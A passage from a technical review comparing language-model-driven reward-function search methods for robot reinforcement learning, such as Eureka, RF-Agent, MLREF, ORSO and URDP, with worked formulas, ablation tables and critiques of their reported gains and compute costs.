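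Choosing among several programs protects the search in a way that commenting on a single one can't. Eureka's running experiment had only one program per iteration, so the person had to notice that the torso penalty had disappeared. With six or sixteen candidates, a person can pick one that still has the penalty.

Yu and colleagues suggest asking people to explain their choices in words. This would take little effort, because somebody who has just compared six videos usually knows what was wrong with the ones they rejected. It would probably also help, since the Gran Turismo searches did much worse without a person's comments.

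## Is there a better search than keeping the single best program?

A Eureka search trains policies on 80 reward programs, but only the winners of the first four iterations appear in a later prompt. The backbone model never receives the training logs of the other 76. The search therefore drops runners-up that lost only by chance, as well as earlier winners that scored higher than their successors.

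Keeping only the best program also discards good components of bad programs. Suppose a program has an excellent component for gripping a drawer handle, but rewards holding the handle so heavily that the arm never pulls. The policy scores zero, so the search discards the whole program, including the grip component.

*RF-Agent* calls this kind of search greedy because it always continues from the best immediate option. A greedy search can get stuck on a program that no small edit improves, even though a very different program would do better. But keeping more programs leaves fewer training runs for the best one.

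### A tree of reward programs

RF-Agent keeps every program in a tree. The root is empty, the first drafts are its children, and each rewrite hangs below the program it started from. To decide what to rewrite next, it uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from game-playing programs. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly moves to the child with the highest

(*Q* − *Q*ₘᵢₙ) / (*Q*ₘₐₓ − *Q*ₘᵢₙ) + λ × [√(2 ln(*N*ₚ + 1) / *N*) + *v*]

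until it reaches a program that has no rewrites yet. *Q* is the child's value, based on its own task score and those of its descendants, and the first term rescales it to between 0 and 1. *N* counts visits to the child and *N*ₚ visits to its parent, so the square root is larger for neglected branches. The exploration weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls in a straight line towards zero.

Suppose there are eight first drafts, and one of them has eight rewrites. If every trained program counts as one visit, *N* is 8 for that draft and 1 for each of the others, and the square roots are 0.83 and 2.35. When λ is 0.36, a draft with no rewrites gets an advantage of 0.55, so the search picks it unless its value is lower by more than about half the scale. When λ has fallen to 0.04, the same difference in visits adds only 0.06, and the search chooses almost entirely by value.

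The last term, *v*, is based on the language model's own rating of each program. The model predicts how an expert would perform the task, then rates how well the reward matches that, from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the ratings into positive shares that add up to 1. The term is meant for hard tasks, where the first programs may all score zero, so *Q* can't separate them.

The rating does little more than break ties. If seven siblings are rated 0.2 and an eighth is rated 0.8, a softmax over all eight gives each of the seven a share of 0.11 and the eighth 0.21, and λ shrinks that difference to less than 0.04. Such a small influence is probably about right, since the model rates the code without seeing any training results.

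The search writes eight programs per step, so a budget of 80 allows at most ten steps, including the first drafts. On the Isaac Gym tasks, the search therefore uses this formula to make only about nine choices.

### Writing and scoring the next eight programs

The eight programs come from five different instructions, all of which include training figures:

| Instruction | Programs per step | What the model sees besides the chosen program |
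|---|---|---|
| Change the structure, for example by adding a component | 2 | Nothing |
| Change the numbers | 2 | Nothing |
| Combine good components (crossover) | 2 | High-scoring programs from the whole tree |
| Work out which past changes helped (path reasoning) | 1 | The program's ancestors |
| Write something structurally different | 1 | Random programs from other branches |

A printed example from the Catch Abreast task shows three of these applied to one parent program. The parent's `smooth_movement_penalty` subtracts 0.01 times the distance between the hands, which doesn't measure smoothness. The structural edit turned this penalty into a bonus for keeping the hands within 0.1 of each other. The numerical edit halved it. The crossover replaced it with an exponential of the same distance and gave it a more fitting name, `hand_coordination_reward`.

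RF-Agent does have a step to correct mismatches between a program's description and its code. After a program runs, the language model replaces the original design idea with a new description based on the code. Later prompts contain these descriptions, so a wrong one could mislead later rewrites. With GPT-4o-mini, leaving out this step lowered the score on Allegro Hand, another object-turning task, from 22.52 to 18.55. On Ant, the score fell only from 6.22 to 5.94, well within the variation between seeds.

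After the new programs have trained, their scores travel back up the tree. Every program on the path to the root gets a new value:

*Q* ← 0.3 × *Q* + 0.7 × (highest *Q* among its children)

A program that scored 5 has a value of 7.8 if its best rewrite scored 9, but 2.9 if its best rewrite scored 2. In the second case, the search can turn to another branch, while Eureka would have to continue from the program that scored 2. The program that scored 5 also stays in the tree, where a crossover can still use it.

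The update's weakness is that it uses the highest score, which luck inflates as it does in Eureka. If eight rewrites are exactly as good as their parent, the update still raises the parent's value by about one standard deviation of the noise in the scores, on average. A branch the search has already tried therefore looks better than an equally good one it hasn't. Game-playing programs can reduce this noise by averaging over thousands of quick simulated games, but here every evaluation is a full training run.

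### What does the tree itself contribute?

RF-Agent's lead over Eureka and Revolve on Isaac Gym was smaller with GPT-4o than with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. On three of the two-handed tasks where human-written rewards work well, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human-written reward's success rate, while Eureka and Revolve reached less than half of it.

Language models may have seen rewards for the standard benchmarks during training, so *RF-Agent* adds two new tasks for the four-legged ant. When the ant had to lie on its back, RF-Agent's reward succeeded 73% of the time and Eureka's 64%. When it had to run to a checkpoint and return, the figures were 82% and 52%. The second task is the better test, because Xie and colleagues had already used a similar lying-down task in 2023.

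The ablations show how much of the lead depends on things other than the tree. These are the scores with GPT-4o-mini:

| Version | Ant | Allegro Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Full RF-Agent | 6.22 | 22.52 |
| Both kinds of edit and path reasoning | 5.94 | 21.26 |
| Both kinds of edit and crossover | 5.77 | 21.90 |
| Only the two kinds of edit | 5.13 | 18.76 |
| Only crossover and path reasoning | 4.85 | 19.21 |
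| All instructions, but no design ideas | 4.96 | 14.64 |
| Revolve | 5.16 | 18.40 |
| Eureka | 4.87 | 13.87 |

When limited to structural and numerical edits, the tree search did about as well as Revolve, which has no tree. Without the design ideas, it did about as well as Eureka, even with the tree and all five instructions. So on these two tasks, the tree alone seems to add little, and much of the gain comes from what the model reads and writes before it produces code.

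The selection rule probably does matter on some tasks, however. The developers also tried replacing the selection formula with depth-first search, which follows one branch down, breadth-first search, which expands a whole layer before the next, and a greedy rule. Each replacement did much worse on at least one of three tasks. But nobody has given Eureka the same design ideas and compared it with the tree search.

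### Recombining code and tuning the numbers separately

In RF-Agent, as in Hazra and colleagues' crossover for REvolve, the language model reads several programs and writes a new one, so it can easily change a component it was supposed to copy. *R∗* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) recombines the code itself. It keeps a population of reward programs divided into modules, and crossover exchanges whole modules between programs. Liu and colleagues describe this as working on the abstract syntax tree, the nested structure that a computer derives from code before running it. The language model supplies new material through mutation.

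R∗ then tunes the coefficients in a separate step. The language model writes several *critic functions*, programs that compare two short segments of recorded behaviour and vote for the better one. Preference learning adjusts the coefficients until the reward program's rankings match the votes.

Suppose a reward for the robot hand has two components, rotation and fingertip contact, each with a weight of 0.5. Rotation adds up to 6 in segment A and 4 in segment B, while contact adds up to 4 in A and 7 in B. The reward is then 5 for A and 5.5 for B. If the critics prefer A, the tuning shifts weight to rotation. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the reward becomes 5.4 for A and 4.9 for B. This step doesn't require training a policy, so the search can correct many numbers using one comparison of recordings.

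According to the conference summary of *R∗*, the system uses a label when at least three of five critics agree. But when five critics choose between two options, at least three always agree, so this rule filters out nothing unless a critic can abstain or call a tie. Voting can still cancel out some mistakes, as it does with human judges, though critics written by the same model probably share some of their errors.

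Setting a reward function's numbers separately from its structure makes sense because, in Eureka, GPT-4 once halved a weight after writing that it would strengthen it. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* also argues that searches that use only a language model are weak at numerical optimisation. In its method, the model chooses the components and Bayesian optimisation tunes their strength, using the scores so far to predict which values are worth trying next.

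Preference tuning has the same limit as CARD's ranking test, however, since a reward that ranks recordings correctly can still train poorly.

Li and colleagues report that R∗'s rewards surpassed human-designed ones, and that agents trained with them learned faster and ended with higher success than agents trained with Eureka's rewards on eight manipulation tasks. The comparisons below leave out R∗, so how it ranks against the newer methods is unclear.

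### A pool of named components

Liu and colleagues go further in MLREF and make the components themselves the thing that the search keeps. Their *module pool* starts with four to six components. Each has a name, a list of inputs, a description of its purpose and a piece of code. The reward is a weighted sum of up to five of them:

*R* = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*m*ₖ

In each iteration the model writes three variants of the pool. It can add, delete or modify a component, or rewrite it together with its description. A policy trains on a reward from each variant, and the search then merges the results:

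1. It discards every variant that scores more than 0.1 below the best score so far.
2. It collects the components of the surviving variants.
3. If two variants have a component with the same name, it keeps the version from the variant that performed better.
4. If no variant survives, it *rolls back* to the previous pool, and the next prompt includes the failed plan and its results.

Rollback protects the search from a bad iteration, but the record score it relies on may be due to luck. On Block Stack, where two hands have to stack blocks, the success rate of MLREF's final reward varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.244. Suppose runs during the search vary as much, and the record is the best score from three equally good variants. A new variant of the same quality would then score more than 0.1 below the record about 64% of the time, and the search would discard it.

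The merge also can't measure how good a component is on its own, so a bad component inside a successful variant survives. The merged pool may also contain a combination that no policy has trained on. The weighted sum limits how components can interact. In the package task, GPT-5 made forward motion count only in proportion to hand contact. MLREF could express that only by putting both quantities into one component, which would then be harder to reuse.

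### Weights from judgement and correlation

MLREF sets the weights by combining the model's judgement with evidence from training. The evidence is a correlation between a component's value *r* and the policy's performance *P*, both smoothed over 30 points of the training log:

*c* = ½ max corr(*P*ₜ₊ₗ, *r*ₜ) + ½ max corr(Δ*P*ₜ₊ₗ, Δ*r*ₜ)

Δ is the change over 30 points. The lag *l* runs from 0 to 10 points, and each maximum uses the lag with the highest correlation. A component can therefore get credit for rising shortly before performance does. For example, a grip component might rise before the first drawer opens.

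The weight of component *i* is

*w*ᵢ = ½*a*ᵢ + ½ exp(*c*ᵢ / 0.25) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ / 0.25),

where *a*ᵢ is the share of the total weight that the language model gave it. The search smooths both *a* and *c* over iterations, with 70% from the newest value and 30% from the old one, so that a single odd run doesn't overturn the weights. To choose the five components, it also adds a temporary bonus of 0.2√ln(*U* + 1) / (*n* + 1), where *n* is how often it has used the component and *U* is the total for all components. This gives new components a chance, but the bonus doesn't enter the weight.

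The formula penalizes components that work by staying nearly constant. For example, suppose the model gives the arm carrying a full cup equal weights for progress towards the shelf and for keeping the cup level. Progress correlates with performance at 0.9, while the tilt component hardly changes and correlates at about 0. The new weights are 0.74 and 0.26, so keeping the cup level reduces the tilt component's weight by almost half.

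The model's half of the weight should protect such a component, but the prompt works against this by recommending components whose values "changed a lot during training".

Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying a component by 100 leaves *c* unchanged but makes its effect on the reward 100 times larger. The empirical half of the weight therefore can't correct a component whose output is far too large, and MLREF relies on the model to keep the components' outputs in similar ranges.

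### Eighty training runs each

Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with RF-Agent and their rerun of Eureka on 17 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all three. Eureka and RF-Agent each got 80 training runs. MLREF got 81, because it ran its whole search three times, with nine iterations of three variants each, and returned the best result.

| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Isaac Gym tasks, average normalised score | 2.135 | 2.625 | 3.288 |
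| Ten two-handed tasks, average success rate | 0.664 | 0.651 | 0.708 |
| Isaac Gym tasks with the highest score | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Two-handed tasks with the highest score | 5 | 3 | 2 |

(The paper calls the first group locomotion, although it includes two robot hands and a cabinet.)

MLREF has the best average in both groups. Liu and colleagues report gains of 25.2% and 6.6% over the better of the other two methods. But Eureka, the oldest method, has the highest score on eight of the 17 tasks, compared with six for MLREF and three for RF-Agent. Some of these wins are tiny, such as on Ant, where the three scores are 12.47, 12.35 and 12.34.

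MLREF's lead on the two-handed tasks comes from Block Stack, where it scored 0.313 against 0.139 for the next best method, and Lift Underarm, where it scored 0.930 against 0.569. Without those two tasks, Eureka would have the highest average, at 0.744 against 0.730 for MLREF. MLREF's lead on Isaac Gym depends heavily on the cabinet task.

The scores also vary a lot between seeds. MLREF's score on Shadow Hand was 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69, and Eureka's success rate on Kettle was 0.441 with a standard deviation of 0.376. Across all ten two-handed tasks, the difference between MLREF and Eureka was 0.044, with a standard error of about 0.038 from this variation. The difference could easily be chance, and the standard error doesn't include the variation between separate runs of the whole search.

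Liu and colleagues were also comparing their own method with others. They kept Eureka's original configuration and used the same model for every method, so the comparison looks reasonably fair. Still, researchers usually spend more time getting their own system to work than on the baselines.

A second outside group, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), reran the older methods on six of the Isaac Gym tasks, this time with Qwen3-Max. *R²E* reports average normalised scores of 1.46 for Eureka, 1.85 for REvolve, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 2.49 for the group's own system. This group is also a competitor, but it had no reason to favour RF-Agent over Eureka. Both outside groups found RF-Agent ahead of Eureka on the Isaac Gym average, although the cabinet task has a large influence on both results.

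R²E is simpler than a tree or a pool of components. It keeps the five highest-scoring programs found so far, and in each iteration a language model writes 16 new candidates from three prompts. The *Explorer* prompt contains the best program and a random one of the other four, with instructions to write something unlike either. The *Guardian* prompt contains only the best program, with instructions to make cautious repairs, such as rescaling a component. The *Evolver* prompt is for combining the best program with another of the five. R²E generates more candidates with the Explorer in early iterations, and more with the Guardian and the Evolver in later ones.

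Keeping the top five programs addresses two of Eureka's losses, since earlier winners and some runners-up stay available. But a good component still disappears if its program never reaches the top five. A program that scored well by luck can also stay there until five others beat its inflated score, because the search doesn't retest the programs it keeps.

### Which parts of MLREF matter?

Liu and colleagues removed one part of MLREF at a time on three tasks. In the table, the last column averages each version's score as a share of the full system's. The row for Eureka uses its scores from the main comparison, and its share is calculated here in the same way:

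| Version | Ant | Block Stack | Bottle Cap | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MLREF | 12.47 | 0.313 | 0.987 | 100% |
| No pool | 11.51 | 0.085 | 0.988 | 73.2% |
| No weight optimisation | 11.68 | 0.044 | 0.829 | 63.9% |
| No reflection | 9.58 | 0.057 | 0.639 | 53.3% |
| Eureka | 12.35 | 0.116 | 0.994 | 78.9% |

The pool, the main idea of the paper, turns out to matter least of the three parts. Removing it cost 8% on Ant and nothing on Bottle Cap, so almost the whole drop comes from Block Stack, where even the full system usually failed. (Changing the backbone model to GPT-4o hurt more than removing any of these parts.)

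Removing reflection hurt the results most. Reflection is the written analysis the model produces before it plans any change. At the start, the model describes what success would look like and how an agent might seem to make progress without finishing. After each iteration, it compares the latest pool with the best one so far and tries to explain the difference. The prompts forbid writing code at this stage and discourage the assumption that good behaviour has to be smooth or human-like. The second instruction suits a search scored only by *F* but would be bad advice for a robot that needs a natural gait.

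Every reduced version of MLREF did worse than Eureka on all three tasks. One explanation is that MLREF's parts depend on one another. For instance, a pool may be of little use if the model doesn't analyse its contents. Another is that MLREF has fewer chances to recover from a bad idea, because it tries three variants per iteration and Eureka tries sixteen. Running MLREF with sixteen variants and fewer iterations would help to distinguish between these explanations.

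The written analysis is probably the first thing to add to an existing Eureka setup. Leaving it out made performance much worse in both RF-Agent and MLREF, and adding it takes a few more language model calls but no extra training runs.

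## What does a search cost, and how can it cost less?

Nearly all of the computation in a search goes into training policies. One Eureka search completed 80 training runs in less than a day on eight A100 GPUs, so it used at most 192 GPU-hours, or 2.4 per run. Eureka used five restarts per task, which makes 400 runs and up to 960 GPU-hours. Across all 29 tasks, that comes to 11,600 training runs.

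Each search also requires a large amount of simulated practice. Lee and colleagues' settings for the Reward Design Agent imply about 1 billion simulation steps per search on ManiSkill and 400 million on HumanoidBench. A physical robot acting 20 times a second would need about 19 months of nonstop operation to take 1 billion steps. Searches on this scale are feasible only because the simulators run thousands of copies of the robot in parallel.

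The language model is probably a small part of the cost of a search, although none of these papers reports how much it cost. If a reward program takes about 700 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), 80 programs come to 56,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The model's share of the cost is larger in systems that use it more heavily, such as the Reward Design Agent, which has it examine up to 120 rollouts per search.

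A more efficient search therefore has to do less training. It can reject reward programs before training any policy on them, as CARD does with its ranking test, or it can cut training short or reuse old experience. Another option is to try to write a reward that needs no search. ORSO and the Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process provide the clearest evidence of a saving, because each was compared with another search that had the same training budget.

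### Stopping weak candidates early

Suppose an iteration has sixteen candidates and a full training run lasts 3,000 epochs. Training all of them to the end costs 48,000 epochs. A cheaper plan is to pause at epochs 375, 750 and 1,500, and drop the worse half each time:

| Stretch of training | Candidates still training | Epochs used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 375 | 16 | 6,000 |
| 375 to 750 | 8 | 3,000 |
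| 750 to 1,500 | 4 | 3,000 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 2 | 3,000 |

The total is 15,000 epochs, 69% fewer than in the original plan. The search could use some of the difference to test more candidates. Starting with 48 instead of 16 would take 45,000 epochs, still fewer than in the original plan. If quality follows a bell curve and the early scores rank the candidates correctly, the best of 48 is on average 2.2 standard deviations above a typical program, compared with 1.77 for the best of 16.

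But early scores can be misleading. Suppose the task is to make a humanoid run fast. One program rewards only speed, and after 300 epochs its robot has learned to lunge forward at 2 metres per second before it falls. Another also rewards staying upright. Its robot spends the first 500 epochs learning to stand, but would reach 6 metres per second by the end of training. At epoch 375 this robot is hardly moving, so if eight others are ahead of it, the search drops the program that would have scored highest.

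Early stopping is even riskier when the task score only records success or failure. If no candidate succeeds before epoch 1,500, all three cuts are random, and the best program has a one-in-eight chance of surviving them. A search could delay the first cut until some candidate succeeds, but it would lose much of the saving. Luck in individual training runs also makes early rankings less reliable.

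### Sharing out training time

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice between reward programs as a problem of dividing up training time. Its system, Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization, starts one policy for each candidate and divides a full training run into 100 slices. At each step, it picks a candidate, trains that candidate's policy for one slice, and measures the task score. Candidates that do well get more slices.

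GPT-4 writes the candidates from prompts similar to Eureka's. Before training, ORSO tries each program in the simulator with a policy that acts at random, and replaces programs that crash or return infinite or undefined values. This check is cheap, but a random policy reaches few of the states that a trained one will. The humanoid reward that ORSO eventually selected is

exp(10*v*) − 1,

where *v* is the speed towards the target. At 1 metre per second it is about 22,000, and at 5 metres per second about 5 × 10²¹. Above 8.9 metres per second it is too large for an ordinary 32-bit number, but a humanoid that moves at random never gets near that speed.

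ORSO can use several selection rules. The one that did best on average is *doubling data-driven regret balancing*, or D³RB, which Dann and colleagues developed for choosing between learning algorithms. *Regret* here is the gap between the score of the best possible policy and the score of the policy just trained. D³RB gives every candidate a coefficient *d*, which is the same for all of them at first, and always trains the candidate with the lowest value of

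*d*√*n*,

where *n* is the number of slices the candidate has had. This product estimates the candidate's total regret so far. After each slice, the rule checks whether the estimate is still plausible. It doubles the candidate's *d* if

average score + *d*/√*n* + margin < highest (average score − margin) among all candidates.

The margins allow for noise in the scores and shrink as a candidate gets more slices. Doubling *d* cuts a candidate's share of the training to a quarter, because *n* must fall by a factor of four to keep the product the same.

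For example, suppose two candidates start with *d* = 1 and have constant averages of 0.8 for A and 0.25 for B, and ignore the margins. They take turns until each has had four slices. B's side of the test is then 0.25 + 1/√4 = 0.75, which is below 0.8, so its *d* doubles to 2. B gets no more slices until A has had 16, and then gets about one for every four of A's. After its fourteenth slice, B fails the test again and its *d* rises to 4. B gets no more slices before A finishes its full run of 100. ORSO therefore uses 114 slices, compared with 200 for training both candidates to the end.

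D³RB never drops a candidate completely, so a slow starter has a better chance than under repeated halving. The chance is limited, however. The test uses the average over all of a candidate's slices, so early failures continue to count against it after it improves. Once any candidate has had a full run, ORSO also replaces the whole set and resets the policies. If B would have started to succeed in its twentieth slice, the search would never find out. (Half of the new candidates are rewrites of the best program and the other half are fresh drafts, which guards against a poor first set.)

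### What does ORSO guarantee?

Zhang, Hong and colleagues prove a limit on how much regret each candidate can accumulate. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

6*d*\*√(*n*\* + 1) + 5*c*√((*n*\* + 1) ln(*K* ln *T* / δ)).

For the best candidate, *n*\* is the number of slices it has had and *d*\* measures how fast its own regret grows. *K* is the number of candidates, *T* is the total number of slices, and *c* is a constant that sets the size of the margins.

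The limit grows roughly with the square root of *n*\*. A candidate that stays a fixed distance below the best possible policy adds the same regret with every slice, so the formula also limits how many slices it can get. When the best candidate's training quadruples, the limit on a bad candidate's slices only about doubles, so the search spends a shrinking share of its time on each bad candidate.

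The proof assumes that, from the start, one candidate has the highest total score whenever all candidates have had the same number of slices, and that its average score keeps rising. It can start slowly, as long as the others start no faster. The assumption fails for the humanoid that first learns to stand, because the lunging robot is ahead of it for hundreds of epochs. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the case that makes early stopping risky, even though the paper's illustration of the selection problem includes a reward that does best early and then levels off.

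### What did ORSO save?

Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks against a naive search, which trains each candidate to the end before starting the next. Both methods had the same simulator training budget, equal to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. With the largest budget, ORSO's average task score was 56% higher.

The budget was only fifteen full runs, though, which is fewer than a single iteration of Eureka uses and too few for the naive search to try all sixteen candidates once. ORSO's advantage might shrink with 80 runs, which would give a naive search time to test and rewrite many programs. The experiment shows that dividing training time among candidates helps when only a few full runs are possible, but it doesn't compare ORSO with a complete Eureka search.

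ORSO reportedly also needs up to eight times fewer GPUs. This figure refers to how long a user has to wait, and is estimated from the time one round of training takes. ORSO on one GPU would reach human-level performance about as fast as a naive search on eight. The naive search can train its candidates in parallel, while ORSO as tested trains one at a time. Zhang, Hong and colleagues leave a parallel version to future work.

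Much simpler selection rules also beat the naive search by a wide margin. One of them, *explore-then-commit*, trains every candidate for five slices and then uses all the remaining training on the one with the best average. With sixteen candidates, the first stage takes only 0.8 times as much training as one full run. The success of such a simple rule suggests that early scores were fairly informative on these tasks. Two of the six tasks only require the agent to keep a pole or a ball balanced, and two others score the distance covered, so most of them reward partial progress from the start of training.

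The most thorough check used 96 reward programs for the four-legged Ant. ORSO had a budget of 15 full training runs, less than a sixth of a run per program if divided equally. To check its choices, Zhang, Hong and colleagues trained policies on all 96 programs with five seeds each, or 480 full runs. The best program averaged 10.24, and many others scored below 5. ORSO's choices included the programs ranked first, fifth and eighth, and the eighth still averaged 9.55. This is strong evidence that the rule can find a good reward on Ant with little training. The same check would be more useful on a task where most candidates score zero for a long time.

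### Filtering programs and tuning their numbers

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues try to avoid training policies on nearly identical programs. Their system, URDP, has the language model write sixteen reward programs. It compares the programs and their components by their text and, using a separate model that converts text into numbers, by their meaning. If several programs are at least 95% similar by either measure, URDP keeps one at random and discards the rest.

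The system also gives each component an *uncertainty score*, the share of the sixteen programs that lack it. A distance component found in twelve programs scores 0.25, and an angular-velocity penalty found in only one scores about 0.94. The score is based on the idea that a language model produces the same components repeatedly when it interprets the task correctly. But rare components can still be useful, and on the Shadow Hand, removing a rare angular-velocity penalty made training worse. URDP therefore keeps unusual programs and gives them more tuning steps than common ones, up to a maximum of ten.

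The Bayesian optimisation that tunes the numbers predicts both a score and an error range for each untested setting. It then trains a policy with the setting that promises the highest *expected improvement*,

average of max(*f* − *y*, 0),

where *f* is the possible score and *y* is the best score so far. Suppose *y* is 0.60. One setting has a predicted score of 0.60, give or take 0.02, and another has 0.55, give or take 0.20. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvements are 0.008 and 0.057, so the tuner tries the second, although its predicted score is lower. URDP reduces the expected improvement of settings far from the best one so far, especially for rare components, to avoid spending training runs on distant settings.

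Yang, Zhou and colleagues wanted to stop the language model from setting the numbers in a reward, and their rerun of Eureka on the Shadow Hand shows why. The second to fifth iterations all produced a reward with the same two components, one for rotation and one for spinning, and changed only the temperatures. Over these four iterations, the rotation temperature was 5, 10, 10 and 50, and the normalised scores were 1.05, 0.90, 1.02 and 0.96. The last three iterations therefore used up to 48 training runs to adjust the temperatures, and the final score was lower than the second iteration's.

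URDP's score on the same task rose from 0.93 to 1.88 in two iterations, but the printed code makes one of the tuning gains look doubtful. After the first iteration, the tuner changed two temperatures from 1.0 to 1.1134, and the score rose by 25%. The original program's calculation doesn't use one of them, `distance_temp`, so changing it does nothing. Unless the tuner also changed other numbers, the whole gain came from making the rotation component 11% more sensitive or from a lucky training run. Including numbers that have no effect also makes the tuner search a larger space for no benefit.

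### Where does URDP's saving come from?

Yang, Zhou and colleagues counted how many training runs each method needed to reach its own best result. Averaged over three benchmarks, URDP needed 52.4% as many as Eureka. Dividing the runs by the number of iterations shows where the saving comes from:

| Benchmark | Runs to peak: Eureka | Runs to peak: URDP | Runs per iteration: Eureka | Runs per iteration: URDP |
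|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 68.7 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Dexterity | 80.1 | 57.8 | 14.6 | 17.0 |
| ManiSkill2 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 16.0 | 19.4 |

URDP uses slightly more training runs per iteration than Eureka, because its tuning adds more runs than its filter saves. It needs fewer runs overall only because it reaches its peak in fewer iterations. Without the filter, URDP needed more runs to get about the same results. But the filter can be too strict. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 95% to 90% on the Allegro Hand, the system trained fewer policies but discarded some good programs, and the final score fell.

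These counts don't compare the methods at an equal budget. They also understate how much searching a user would have to do, because a user can tell that a search has peaked only after further iterations fail to improve on it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues waited for at least two such iterations before treating a curve as finished.

They also report a comparison in which every method had the same number of training runs:

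| Benchmark and score | Human-written reward | Text2Reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym: normalised score | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Dexterity: success rate | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill2: success rate | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

This is better evidence that URDP uses its training runs well. The paper gives the gains over Eureka as 132%, 45% and 76%. The last two agree with the table, but the first should be about 113%. On Isaac Gym, a single task with a very high normalised score can raise the average a lot, so I would put more weight on the success rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing Bayesian optimisation with the language model, still tuning the numbers in a separate step. This version did worse with the same number of runs, so Bayesian optimisation itself seems to help.

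### Reusing old experience

When Eureka discards a candidate reward function, it also discards the simulator data from that candidate's policy. *LaRes* (2025) describes a system that keeps this data and uses it to train policies on other reward functions.

A reward program doesn't affect which state follows from a given state and action, so the system can compute a new program's rewards from stored steps without running the simulator again. Suppose a robot arm in state *s* takes action *a* and reaches state *s*′, in which the cup in its gripper is 2 centimetres closer to the shelf and tilted by 10 degrees. A program that rewards only progress might give this step 0.2, while a later version that penalises tilting might give it 0.1. The system can compute both rewards from the same record of *s*, *a* and *s*′.

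The learning algorithm also has to accept experience from other policies. *Off-policy* algorithms do. A typical one learns an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward after taking action *a* in state *s*, and moves it towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. The formula contains the reward *r* and the next state, but not the policy that chose *a*. When the reward program changes, the algorithm can replace *r* and continue learning from the same record. PPO, which Eureka uses, needs recent experience from the policy it is improving, so adding a store of old experience to Eureka would mean changing the learning algorithm.

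LaRes stores experience from all its policies together and labels every record with the reward from every reward program. With sixteen programs, one simulator step provides sixteen training examples. When the language model revises a program, the system relabels the old records. It chooses between its best policies with *Thompson sampling*, which randomly draws a plausible score for each policy based on the evidence and picks the policy with the highest draw, so it still occasionally picks policies whose scores are uncertain.

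Changing the reward during training can also damage a policy. If the new rewards are ten times larger, the old estimates of future reward are far too low. Correcting them may change the policy enough to ruin what it had learned. LaRes rescales the rewards and limits changes to the policy's parameters to prevent this.

Relabelling old experience saves simulation, but every policy still needs its own learning updates. The saving should therefore matter most with a slow simulator or a physical robot, and less in Isaac Gym, where simulation is fast. Old experience also covers only the situations that earlier policies reached. If no arm has lifted the cup, relabelling can't show how a new reward would score lifting it.

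Sharing experience also makes it harder to judge a reward program. A policy with a poor reward can learn from another policy's successes, so its score is a weaker measure of how well the reward would train a policy from scratch. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward should therefore retrain with it alone, though this doesn't matter if the only goal is a trained robot. The conference summary of *LaRes* claims better sample efficiency (more learning from the same number of steps) than strong baselines but gives no figures, so the size of the saving is unclear.

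*Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) also improves the reward function and the policy together, and describes the result as an exponential speed-up. There is reason for caution, because Lee and colleagues saw only a small gain when they let Eureka continue from the previous best policy, although they measured success rather than speed.

### Can a better first draft replace the search?

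Zhang, Gao and colleagues, who developed the Progress Reward Model, try to make a search unnecessary. The language model writes the list of subtasks and the progress function Φ in a single exchange. The reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ is

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + bonus for success.

When an episode's rewards are added up with the usual discounting, nearly all the progress terms cancel. After *T* steps, what remains of them is

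γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

The first state doesn't depend on the policy, and γᵀ is only 0.0066 when γ = 0.99 and an episode lasts 500 steps. The success bonus therefore determines which policy is best, and mistakes in Φ have little effect on that ranking.

The program printed in the paper contains such a mistake. In the task of picking up an object and moving it to a goal, progress should rise from 0 to 4 over four subtasks. It reaches almost 3 as the object approaches the goal, but the code sets it to 1 in the last subtask. Suppose progress is 2.8 just before the object arrives. If Φ were the reward itself, the robot would earn 2.8 per step for stopping just short of the goal and 1 per step for finishing. With the formula above, finishing causes a single loss of about 1.8, and the two outcomes differ by only about 0.01 at the end of a 500-step episode, much less than any reasonable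 bonus.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested a version that used progress directly as the reward. The total reward rose during training, but the success rate rose early and then fell. The fault in the printed program would produce this pattern, although other faults could too.

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast a policy will learn. A second theorem in the paper shows that, for a simple form of Q-learning, adding the progress terms has the same effect as adding Φ to the learner's initial estimates of future reward. The learner therefore starts with better estimates if Φ is good, but has to correct them if Φ is bad. The experiments used two neural-network methods, PPO and SAC, for which the theorem is only a rough guide.

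Training takes little compute compared with a search, because it needs five runs instead of 80. On a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, training five policies with different seeds took about an hour in total for a Meta-World task, and between one and ten hours for a ManiSkill task. But Zhang, Gao and colleagues didn't compare their method with Eureka or any other search, so their results don't show how much the progress function reduces the need for search, or how often a single draft of it is good enough.

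## Does the loop work outside simulated robotics?

In most of the searches so far, a fast simulator trains policies on thousands of copies of a robot, and the reward program reads exact positions and speeds. REvolve's car and the Gran Turismo drivers differ from these robots, but their rewards read the same kind of numbers. Researchers have applied the loop to a language model solving maths problems, where there is no position to read, and to an agent exploring Minecraft, which sees only a small part of its world. They have also applied it to a hundred trucks that have to coordinate with one another.

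### A reward for a written answer

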